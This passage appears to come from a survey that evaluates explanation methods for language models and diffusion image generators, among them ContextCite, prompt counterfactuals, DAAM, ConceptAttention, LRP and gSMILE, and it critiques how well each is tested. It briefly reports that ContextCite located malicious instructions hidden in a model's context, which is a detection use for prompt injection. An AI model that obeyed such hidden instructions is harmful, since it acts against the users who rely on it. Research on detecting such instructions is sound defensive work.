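ContextCite removes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and computes *F*. It repeats this, typically 32 times, and fits a linear formula to the results. An article can have more than 32 sentences, in which case an ordinary fit would have no unique solution. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets most of them to zero. This suits the task because, in the question-answering and summarising tests, only a few sentences changed the probability by a factor of two or more when removed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98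 sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect.

Removing many sentences at once also helps when two of them state the same fact. If removing both lowers *F* by 4 but removing either one alone changes nothing, a linear fit over all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 2 instead of zero. But many of the altered contexts differ greatly from the original, so the explanation is less local than LIME's or gSMILE's.

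Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. Two had questions about Wikipedia articles or several documents, and the third had news articles to summarise. They measured how much the logarithm of the response's probability fell when they removed the highest-ranked sentences, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences. With only 32 altered contexts per explanation, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

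This is much stronger evidence than gSMILE's, though both tests measure almost the same quantity that ContextCite learns to predict. ContextCite's practical uses provide a more independent check. When malicious instructions were hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked the malicious sentence as the most influential more than 95 per cent of the time. Llama 3 8B was also better at answering questions, and at judging whether its own answers were correct, when given only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest.

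ContextCite also takes little compute for a masking method, because the model only scores a stored response instead of generating new ones. But it doesn't work with an interface that returns only text.

### Prompt counterfactuals

To explain why a model tends to write toxic or gloomy text, Goethals and colleagues run each prompt several times and pass the outputs to a classifier, because the probability of a stored response can't explain this tendency. The target score is the average classifier score or the share of outputs with the unwanted property. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal from the prompt brings this score below a threshold, provided no smaller part of the set would do so.

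Their algorithm first checks that the full prompt scores above the threshold. It then masks each word separately with underscores, generates a new group of outputs and recomputes the score. If masking a word brings the score below the threshold, that word is an explanation by itself. The algorithm next tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest and most promising, and skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

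The main tests used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first case study, the models wrote articles from news headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", the classifier labelled OLMo's article right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced that number to 0, and masking "to" reduced it to 1.

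The result for "to" is hard to interpret. If masking it had no effect and the true rate were 80 per cent, getting only one right-leaning article in ten would be almost impossible. The underscores may have changed how OLMo processed the headline, in which case the explanation reflects the mask and not the word's meaning.

Sampling error is a bigger problem when the score starts close to the threshold, which was 5 out of 10 in this study. If a prompt gives right-leaning articles 60 per cent of the time, a word with no effect has a 17 per cent chance of being counted as an explanation. In a headline of 13 such words, at least one would probably be counted.

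Goethals and colleagues therefore also tested whether the words they found mattered in new headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts, and selected 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. Of the articles OLMo wrote from these headlines, 49.8 per cent were right-leaning, compared with 38.3 per cent for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", reduced the share to 31.4 per cent.

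Both differences are statistically significant, so the explanations identified something general. But the cause could be in either model. OLMo may write differently about "Netanyahu", or the classifier may associate the name with right-leaning outlets and react when OLMo repeats it in the article. Replacing the same number of random words would have shown how much of the drop came from rewording alone.

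The second study looked for toxic text, with 100 runs per prompt and a threshold of 5 toxic outputs. Some prompts barely exceeded the threshold. One scored 6 with OLMo, and if its true rate were 6 per cent, a word with no effect would pass as an explanation 28 per cent of the time. The researchers then had another model write new prompts around five words taken from the explanations. OLMo's responses to these prompts were toxic 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent when the words came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts and 0.6 per cent for the original collection. The difference between 3.0 and 2.3 per cent could easily be chance, since each condition had 100 samples and the standard deviations were around 15 percentage points.

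The third study explained why some long prompts led to stories with negative sentiment, and masked whole sentences. An explanation contained a little over two sentences on average. To see whether this information was useful, the researchers had a model paraphrase the sentences in the explanations and, for comparison, the same number of random sentences:

| Change to the prompt | Average negative sentiment of OLMo's stories |
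|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Random sentences paraphrased | 0.31 |
| Sentences from the explanations paraphrased | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement thus came from paraphrasing itself. Goethals and colleagues note that chatbots tend to rephrase text more positively, and that the random sentence was also part of an explanation in 31.6 per cent of cases.

Prompt counterfactuals have the clearest target score of the methods described so far, because the user chooses the property and the threshold. They also require the most computation. For a 20-word prompt, masking each word in turn and generating 10 outputs per version takes 210 complete generations, including 10 for the original prompt. Masking each of the 190 pairs of words would take another 1,900.

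### Gradients and relevance

A user with access to the weights can avoid most of this computation. AttnLRP starts from the score of one chosen token and passes relevance back through every layer to the prompt, which takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on language models including Llama 2 and Mixtral and found it more faithful than the other methods they compared. It can also show which of the model's internal units contributed to the token.

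A single backward pass can explain a longer passage if the target score is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. The ContextCite comparison used this score for its gradient method, which measured how sensitive a sentence's probability was to small changes in each source sentence. That method did no better than ContextCite did with 32 removals. A plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, but the test removed whole sentences. AttnLRP was not among the main methods compared, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done.

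Speed matters most for long inputs. A prompt of 10,000 tokens still needs only one backward pass, although the pass takes longer and uses more memory. The result is one value per token, which the user has to combine by sentence or paragraph to interpret. If the words in a sentence have strong but opposite effects, their values can cancel out when added, making the sentence look unimportant.

### Heatmaps for each word about a picture

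Each word in a vision-language model's answer can have its own heatmap over the picture. The target score is the word's raw score or probability, given the picture, the question and the words before it. Any of the gradient, attention or masking methods can compute the map. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to captions in 2016, but they explained the log probability of the whole caption, so each caption had only one map.

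Earlier words can distort the map for a later one. Suppose a model describes a photograph as "A dog chases a ball". When it writes "ball", it also uses the internal states for "dog" and "chases", which contain information from the part of the picture showing the dog. The map for "ball" may therefore highlight the dog as well. In a long description, the map for each new word can include traces of everything the model has already mentioned.

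Token Activation Map, a method from 2025, estimates how much of a word's map comes from the earlier words and removes that part. An invented example with two regions shows the idea:

| Map | Region with the dog | Region with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Original map for "ball" | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Part estimated from "dog" and "chases" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Corrected map for "ball" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The original map is brightest on the dog, and the corrected one is brightest on the ball. The corrected map would clearly score higher on a test of whether the map covers the named object. But the model may have written "ball" partly because it saw a dog running, especially if the ball is small or blurred. In that case, removing the dog's contribution makes the map better at locating the ball but worse at explaining why the model wrote the word. Heatmaps for object detectors involve the same choice between locating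 the object and explaining the output.

Some words that a vision-language model generates hardly depend on the picture. Language models learn which words usually follow one another, so "ball" may be likely after "a dog chases a" even with no picture. A user can check this by keeping the text and replacing the picture with a blank one. If the probability of "ball" falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, most of it came from the text and a bright heatmap would be misleading, whereas a fall to 0.1 would show that the picture mattered a great deal. This check matters most when the model mentions an object that isn't in the picture, because a heatmap scaled to its own maximum always has a bright spot, even if the model relied almost entirely on the text.

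Research on large pretrained vision models has relied more on models that produce explanations as part of their answer than on separate heatmaps. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' collection, 76 studies build such models, for example with named concepts or written reasoning, and only 20 use *post hoc* methods.

### Long answers, tools and conversations

ContextCite can explain a long answer one statement at a time, but it keeps the preceding part of the answer fixed. Suppose a source sentence leads a model to write "The company lost money" and then "Its shares will probably fall". When ContextCite explains the second statement, the first stays in place, even in the runs without the source sentence. The source may get almost no credit, although the model would never have predicted a fall without it. Scoring both statements together gives the source some credit, but the result is then no longer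 about the prediction alone.

Written reasoning makes this worse because it puts many more statements between the source and the answer. DeltaTrace can score the reasoning together with the answer, but scoring a stored chain of reasoning doesn't show which other chain the model would have written.

The difference between testing on a stored text and testing with a new run is largest for agents, which are language models that search the web or use other software in several steps. Suppose an agent reads document A, which mentions document B, then opens B and finds the answer there. If a user removes A from the stored record, B is still present and the answer remains just as probable, so A looks irrelevant. If the agent starts again without A, it may never find B. Only the new run measures A's full effect, but it takes far more computation. Testing 32 altered versions of a 30-call task, with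 10 runs each, takes 9,600 model calls, and the web pages may change in the meantime.

In a conversation, the input also contains the model's own earlier replies. Removing a user's first message leaves behind replies that refer to it, but regenerating those replies may make the user's later messages irrelevant. Commercial chatbots can also use stored information about the user, and an explanation that covers only the visible prompt would miss the effect of that information. Goethals and colleagues suggest applying prompt counterfactuals to this stored information and to earlier conversations, but leave this to future work.

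## Adapted methods for diffusion image generators and editors

A viewer may want to know which word of the prompt produced a particular region of a generated picture. For an edited photograph, they may want to know which word of the instruction, or which part of the original, drove the change. These questions need different target scores because the first concerns only some of the pixels, while the second needs a measure of how much, or in what way, the whole picture changed.

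### Cross-attention maps

The usual way to link words to regions is to read the generator's cross-attention weights. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) did this for Stable Diffusion. In each cross-attention layer, every location in the unfinished picture has a weight for each word of the prompt, and these weights sum to 1. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", the weights for "hat" across all locations form a small, coarse heatmap.

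A generator with 16 such layers, 8 heads per layer and 30 denoising steps makes 3,840 of these small heatmaps for each word. DAAM enlarges them all to the size of the picture and adds them up:

map for word *k* = Σ enlarged(*A*ₖ), summed over all steps, layers and heads

*A*ₖ is one small heatmap for that word. To turn the total into an outline, DAAM keeps the pixels whose values are at least a set fraction of the maximum. If the maximum is 1,000 and the fraction is 0.4, it keeps pixels with values of at least 400.

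Tang and colleagues had ruled out masking because even small changes to the prompt gave very different pictures. They had ruled out gradients because every pixel would need its own backward pass at every step, which is nearly 8 million passes for a 512 by 512 pixel picture made in 30 steps. But that many passes are needed only to explain each pixel separately. A user who asks about one region can reduce it to a single number, such as a classifier's score for "hat", and then needs only one backward pass through the whole run.

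DAAM was tested on 200 generated pictures, half of them from ordinary COCO captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped around. The test measured how much DAAM's outlines of the named objects overlapped with outlines drawn by hand. With a threshold of 0.4, the average overlap was 60.7 per cent for the ordinary captions and 58.3 per cent for the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture as the object would have scored about 20 per cent, and CLIPSeg, a model trained on outlines, scored about 71 per cent.

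Verbs and adjectives don't name objects with clear outlines, so Tang and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate how well the heatmaps reflected the words. The raters scored nouns, verbs and adjectives at about "good" on a five-point scale, and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". They found many other words, such as "the", too abstract to judge.

Both tests measure plausibility, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge for the ratings. Like the pointing game, the outline test would penalise a map for "zebra" that also marked dry grass, even if the word had caused the model to generate the grass.

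Later work has moved away from DAAM's plain sum of attention maps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) measures how strongly each attention head responds to a concept and favours the relevant heads, whereas DAAM counts all heads equally. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still takes its word maps from DAAM but keeps the denoising steps separate, so users can see when two words start to compete for the same part of the picture.

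### Whether attention shows cause

Like attention rollout, these maps leave out the value vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose the weights at a location are 0.9 for "village" and 0.1 for "snowy", and the values, simplified to single numbers, are 1 and 20. Then "village" contributes 0.9 and "snowy" contributes 2, although the attention map makes "village" look nine times as important.

The text encoder also mixes information between words before cross-attention begins. In "a wooden shovel in a shed", the vector for "shed" may already contain information from "wooden". If the shed comes out wooden, the attention map may attribute the wood to "shed" rather than "wooden".

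Tang and colleagues showed what attention does and doesn't determine by storing the attention maps for the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and making the generator reuse them with other adjectives in place of "rusty". The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". The colour of a car spread to the street behind it in the same way.

Fixing the maps kept the layout the same, so attention helps to cause the picture. The editing method Prompt-to-Prompt relies on this to change a picture's content without moving the objects. But identical maps produced different sheds, so a map can't show what a word did to a region. In this case, DAAM's map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel, which fits the word's effect on the shed. However, Tang and colleagues show only three prompts of this kind and don't measure how often the map and the effect agree.

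Their other main finding was that prompts naming two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", produced both 52 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for dissimilar things. The two words' maps also overlapped about twice as much when the things were similar (47 per cent against 23). When the overlap was high, at most 36 per cent of the pictures were correct, compared with more than 70 per cent when it was low. This finding is harder to interpret. The generator may confuse the two words and therefore draw one animal. But if it draws one animal for some other reason, both words' maps may highlight that animal, and the overlap is then a result of the failure.

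*Diffusion Probe* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using maps from the early steps, before the picture is finished. In its examples, objects that come out well have compact early maps, while objects that fail have maps that are scattered or keep shifting. A small network can therefore predict the quality of the result from the early maps. This is useful for abandoning bad runs, but it doesn't show that scattered maps cause bad pictures, because an unlucky seed could cause both.

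Researchers can make a map for a word that wasn't in the prompt, so a map needn't show a cause. OVAM, a method that *BiasMap* (2025) uses to look for social biases in generated pictures, combines the image's queries from the original run with keys from a new text. If the prompt was "a doctor at work", a user can still map the word "man". The map may correctly mark the doctor's face, but the word "man" can't have produced that face. The map shows where the generator's internal representation of the picture matches the word.

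### Maps for diffusion transformers

Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer in which words and image patches exchange information. The words' representations change from layer to layer, so a user can't get a map for a new word without adding it to the prompt, which would change the picture.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solve this with extra tokens for concepts that the user names, such as "cat" and "sky". These tokens pass through the same layers as the prompt and take in information from the image patches and from one another. No information flows back from them, so the picture stays exactly the same. The method then compares the output vector *o* of each patch with that of each concept:

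map = softmax(*o*_patch · *o*_concept)

The softmax runs over the concepts, so each patch's shares add up to 1. If a patch has products of 2 with "cat", 0 with "sky" and 0 with "grass", the shares are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the user leaves "cat" off the list, "sky" and "grass" get about half each, even though the patch shows a cat. The result therefore depends on which concepts the user chooses, as it does in TCAV.

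Helbling and colleagues measured how well the maps matched the outlines of objects in photographs. These are the average overlaps in per cent, with two methods for vision transformers included for comparison:

| Method and model | ImageNet pictures | VOC, one class | VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Plain cross-attention, Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
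| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method, CLIP | 62.0 | 57.1 | – |
| Attention, DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels, and its attention map does not depend on any word. DINO nearly matched ConceptAttention on the ImageNet pictures, most of which have one main object. ConceptAttention's advantage is much clearer on pictures with several classes, where a method has to tell the objects apart.

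Helbling and colleagues ran the test by adding noise to real photographs and passing them through Flux, so it provides little evidence of how Flux responds to a prompt. The concept tokens can't influence the picture, so their maps can only show where a concept appears. Someone who finds an unwanted dragon in a generated picture can use ConceptAttention to outline it, but not to find out which word of the prompt caused it.

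Words for relations between objects are even harder to mark on an image, because a phrase like "left of" doesn't correspond to an object. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies transformers where text affects the image only through cross-attention. It searches more than 10 million attention maps for stable links between types of word and types of image region, and warns that averaging maps over many images and prompts can hide specific interactions.

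A better generator doesn't necessarily give better explanations either. Lakhani and colleagues describe a study by Dombrowski and colleagues in which fine-tuning a diffusion model for better performance made attributions less accurate.

### Relevance propagation and gradients

Methods that trace the output back through the whole network take the value vectors and the other layers into account. Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, adapted LRP in this way. Their software works as follows:

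1. It generates a picture and stores the U-Net's activations, weights and noise estimates at every denoising step.
2. It starts from the network's last activations and passes relevance back through the layers, to the noisy picture and to the words.
3. It uses the noisy picture's relevance as the starting point for the step before, and repeats this back to the first step.
4. It turns the relevance values into heatmaps, and shows the relevance of each word in a bar chart.

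This version of LRP starts from all the final activations together instead of a single target score, so the result explains the whole picture rather than one object in it, such as a cat. The software also rescales the relevance at every step, so the values need not add up to the starting total. It produces the heatmaps with the decoder that turns Stable Diffusion's internal representation into pictures. Because that decoder learned to produce pictures, it could make a heatmap look more meaningful than the relevance values are.

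In their main example, "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", the relevance of "cat" and "sitting" rose as the picture took shape. The relevance of "window" stayed low, even though the outline of a window was visible by step 13. The word may have been unnecessary, since "sill" already suggests a window, or the method may have underestimated its relevance. Generating the picture again with the same seed and without "window" would have helped show which explanation was right.

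Auman and colleagues instead tested the tool on 35 people, mostly students with little experience of generative AI. Participants rated how well they understood Stable Diffusion's workings, and the average rose from 1.97 to 3.83 out of 5. That suggests the tool is good for teaching. But the study didn't compare it with a version without the heatmaps, and people can feel that they understand a model better after seeing an unfaithful explanation.

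*Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), a thesis at Addis Ababa University, presents DiffuSAGE, which combines Aumann–Shapley values, integrated gradients and cross-attention maps. The Aumann–Shapley value extends the Shapley value to inputs that can be added gradually, and integrated gradients computes exactly this value when the score is smooth. The cross-attention maps add the link to regions of the picture.

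On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DiffuSAGE improved the insertion score by 12.4 per cent and the deletion score by 9.1 per cent compared with two earlier methods for diffusion models, DF-RISE and DF-CAM. Insertion and deletion scores come closer to measuring faithfulness than outlines or self-ratings do, but they depend on the method used to score a generated picture. As with classifiers, the new method performed best in the work that introduced it.

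### gSMILE on image editors

Explaining a model by removing words from its prompt should be easier for an image editor than for a generator, because an editor starts from an existing picture, which keeps most of the scene in place when the instruction changes. Dehghani applied gSMILE to three editors: InstructPix2Pix; Img2Img-Turbo, which edits in a single denoising step; and Diffusers-Inpaint, which specialises in filling in parts of a picture.

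gSMILE uses the same procedure here as for language models, except that the target score is a distance between pictures. The vision model DINOv2 converts each edited picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and gSMILE computes the Wasserstein distance between the results of the full and the shortened instruction. The input picture stays the same throughout.

The main example is the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing". InstructPix2Pix still added snow when the instruction was only "to make snowing", but not when it was "weather to" or "Transform the to it". The word "snowing" therefore got by far the largest weight across ten pictures. This result is correct, but the test was easy, because most people would have picked the same word without an explanation method.

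Nouns and adjectives such as "snowy" had a more consistent influence than words ending in "-ing" or phrases with "make" and "must", so they are probably the better choice for users who want predictable edits.

Dehghani's quantitative results are as follows:

| Measure | InstructPix2Pix | Img2Img-Turbo | Diffusers-Inpaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with chosen key words, ten instructions (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
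| Agreement with chosen key words, ten pictures (AUROC) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Stability: overlap after adding "###" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fidelity: weighted *R*² with 32 variants | 0.78 | 0.53 | – |
| Fidelity: weighted *R*² with 64 variants | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Fidelity: weighted *R*² with 128 variants | 0.68 | 0.39 | – |
| Fidelity: weighted *R*² with 256 variants | 0.51 | 0.60 | – |
| Seconds for 60 variants, gSMILE | 1,208 | 1,222 | 277 |
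| Seconds for 60 variants, LIME | 1,013 | 983 | 263 |

The stability score is much better than the 0.44 to 0.62 found for language models. But a stable explanation can evidently still pick out the wrong words, since the score is the same for all three editors, including Diffusers-Inpaint, for which gSMILE ranked the key words worse than chance.

The poor agreement for Diffusers-Inpaint may come from the editor rather than from gSMILE. Dehghani attributes the low fidelity to the editor's poor performance. If an instruction has little effect on the editor's output, a faithful explanation should not give the key words high weights, yet the agreement test would count that as a failure.

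The fidelity figures for InstructPix2Pix are reasonably high, so a sum of separate word effects describes much of its behaviour on this instruction. But the figures vary a good deal. A separate comparison of distance measures, which used 30 variants and Wasserstein distances throughout, gave an *R*² of 0.95 for the same editor. Dehghani notes that removing a single word can change the output abruptly, which a linear formula describes badly, and suggests trying more flexible formulas for diffusion models.

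Running gSMILE took 19 to 24 per cent longer than running LIME on the first two editors and 5 per cent longer on Diffusers-Inpaint. Each variant took about 20 seconds, so 60 variants took 20 minutes. Removing the seven words of the snow instruction one at a time would take less than three minutes.

gSMILE gives each word one weight, and doesn't show where in the picture the word acted. Dehghani's conclusion claims that the heatmaps also reveal which regions each word affected, but the method colours only the words of the instruction. If a user asks for a green car and the street turns green as well, "green" gets a high weight whether or not the colour has spread. Subtracting the picture made without the word from the picture made with it, using the same seed, would show the difference directly. Dehghani suggests combining gSMILE with DAAM in future work, which would add a location but also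 the uncertainty about what attention shows.

gSMILE also doesn't show which part of the input picture mattered, because it never changes that picture. *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an editor that fails to carry out "remove the pedestrian". The user can't tell whether it misunderstood the instruction or was unable to do the edit. gSMILE probably wouldn't show which happened, because if the pedestrian stays in every version, all the distances are small and so are all the weights. Masking the pedestrian or the background in the input picture might help, but it would take much more computation.

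### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ as much in the question they answer as in how well they answer it:

| Method | What it links | Access | Extra computation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Prompt words to regions | Weights | Adding up stored maps | Overlap with outlines, human ratings |
| ConceptAttention | Any named concept to regions | Weights | A few extra tokens | Overlap with outlines in photographs |
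| LRP for Stable Diffusion | Words and regions to the whole output | Weights | Stored activations and a backward pass through every step | Users' ratings of the tool |
| DiffuSAGE | Prompt words to image content | Weights | Repeated gradient calculations | Insertion and deletion scores |
| gSMILE | Instruction words to the size of the change | Outputs only | 60 edits, or about 5 to 20 minutes | Fit of the linear formula, agreement with chosen words |

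For a closed editor, gSMILE and simple word removal are the only options in the table. With an open model, DAAM and ConceptAttention need almost no extra computation, so they are good for forming a hypothesis, such as "the word 'rusty' affected the shed". The user can then test it by changing the word and generating the picture again.

This test is harder to run on a generator because changing one word can rearrange the whole picture, even with the same seed, so there may be no shed in the same place to compare. Holding the attention maps fixed, as Tang and colleagues did, keeps the layout and makes the comparison possible. But it also removes any effect the word had on the layout, so the result shows only how the word changed the appearance of things already in place.
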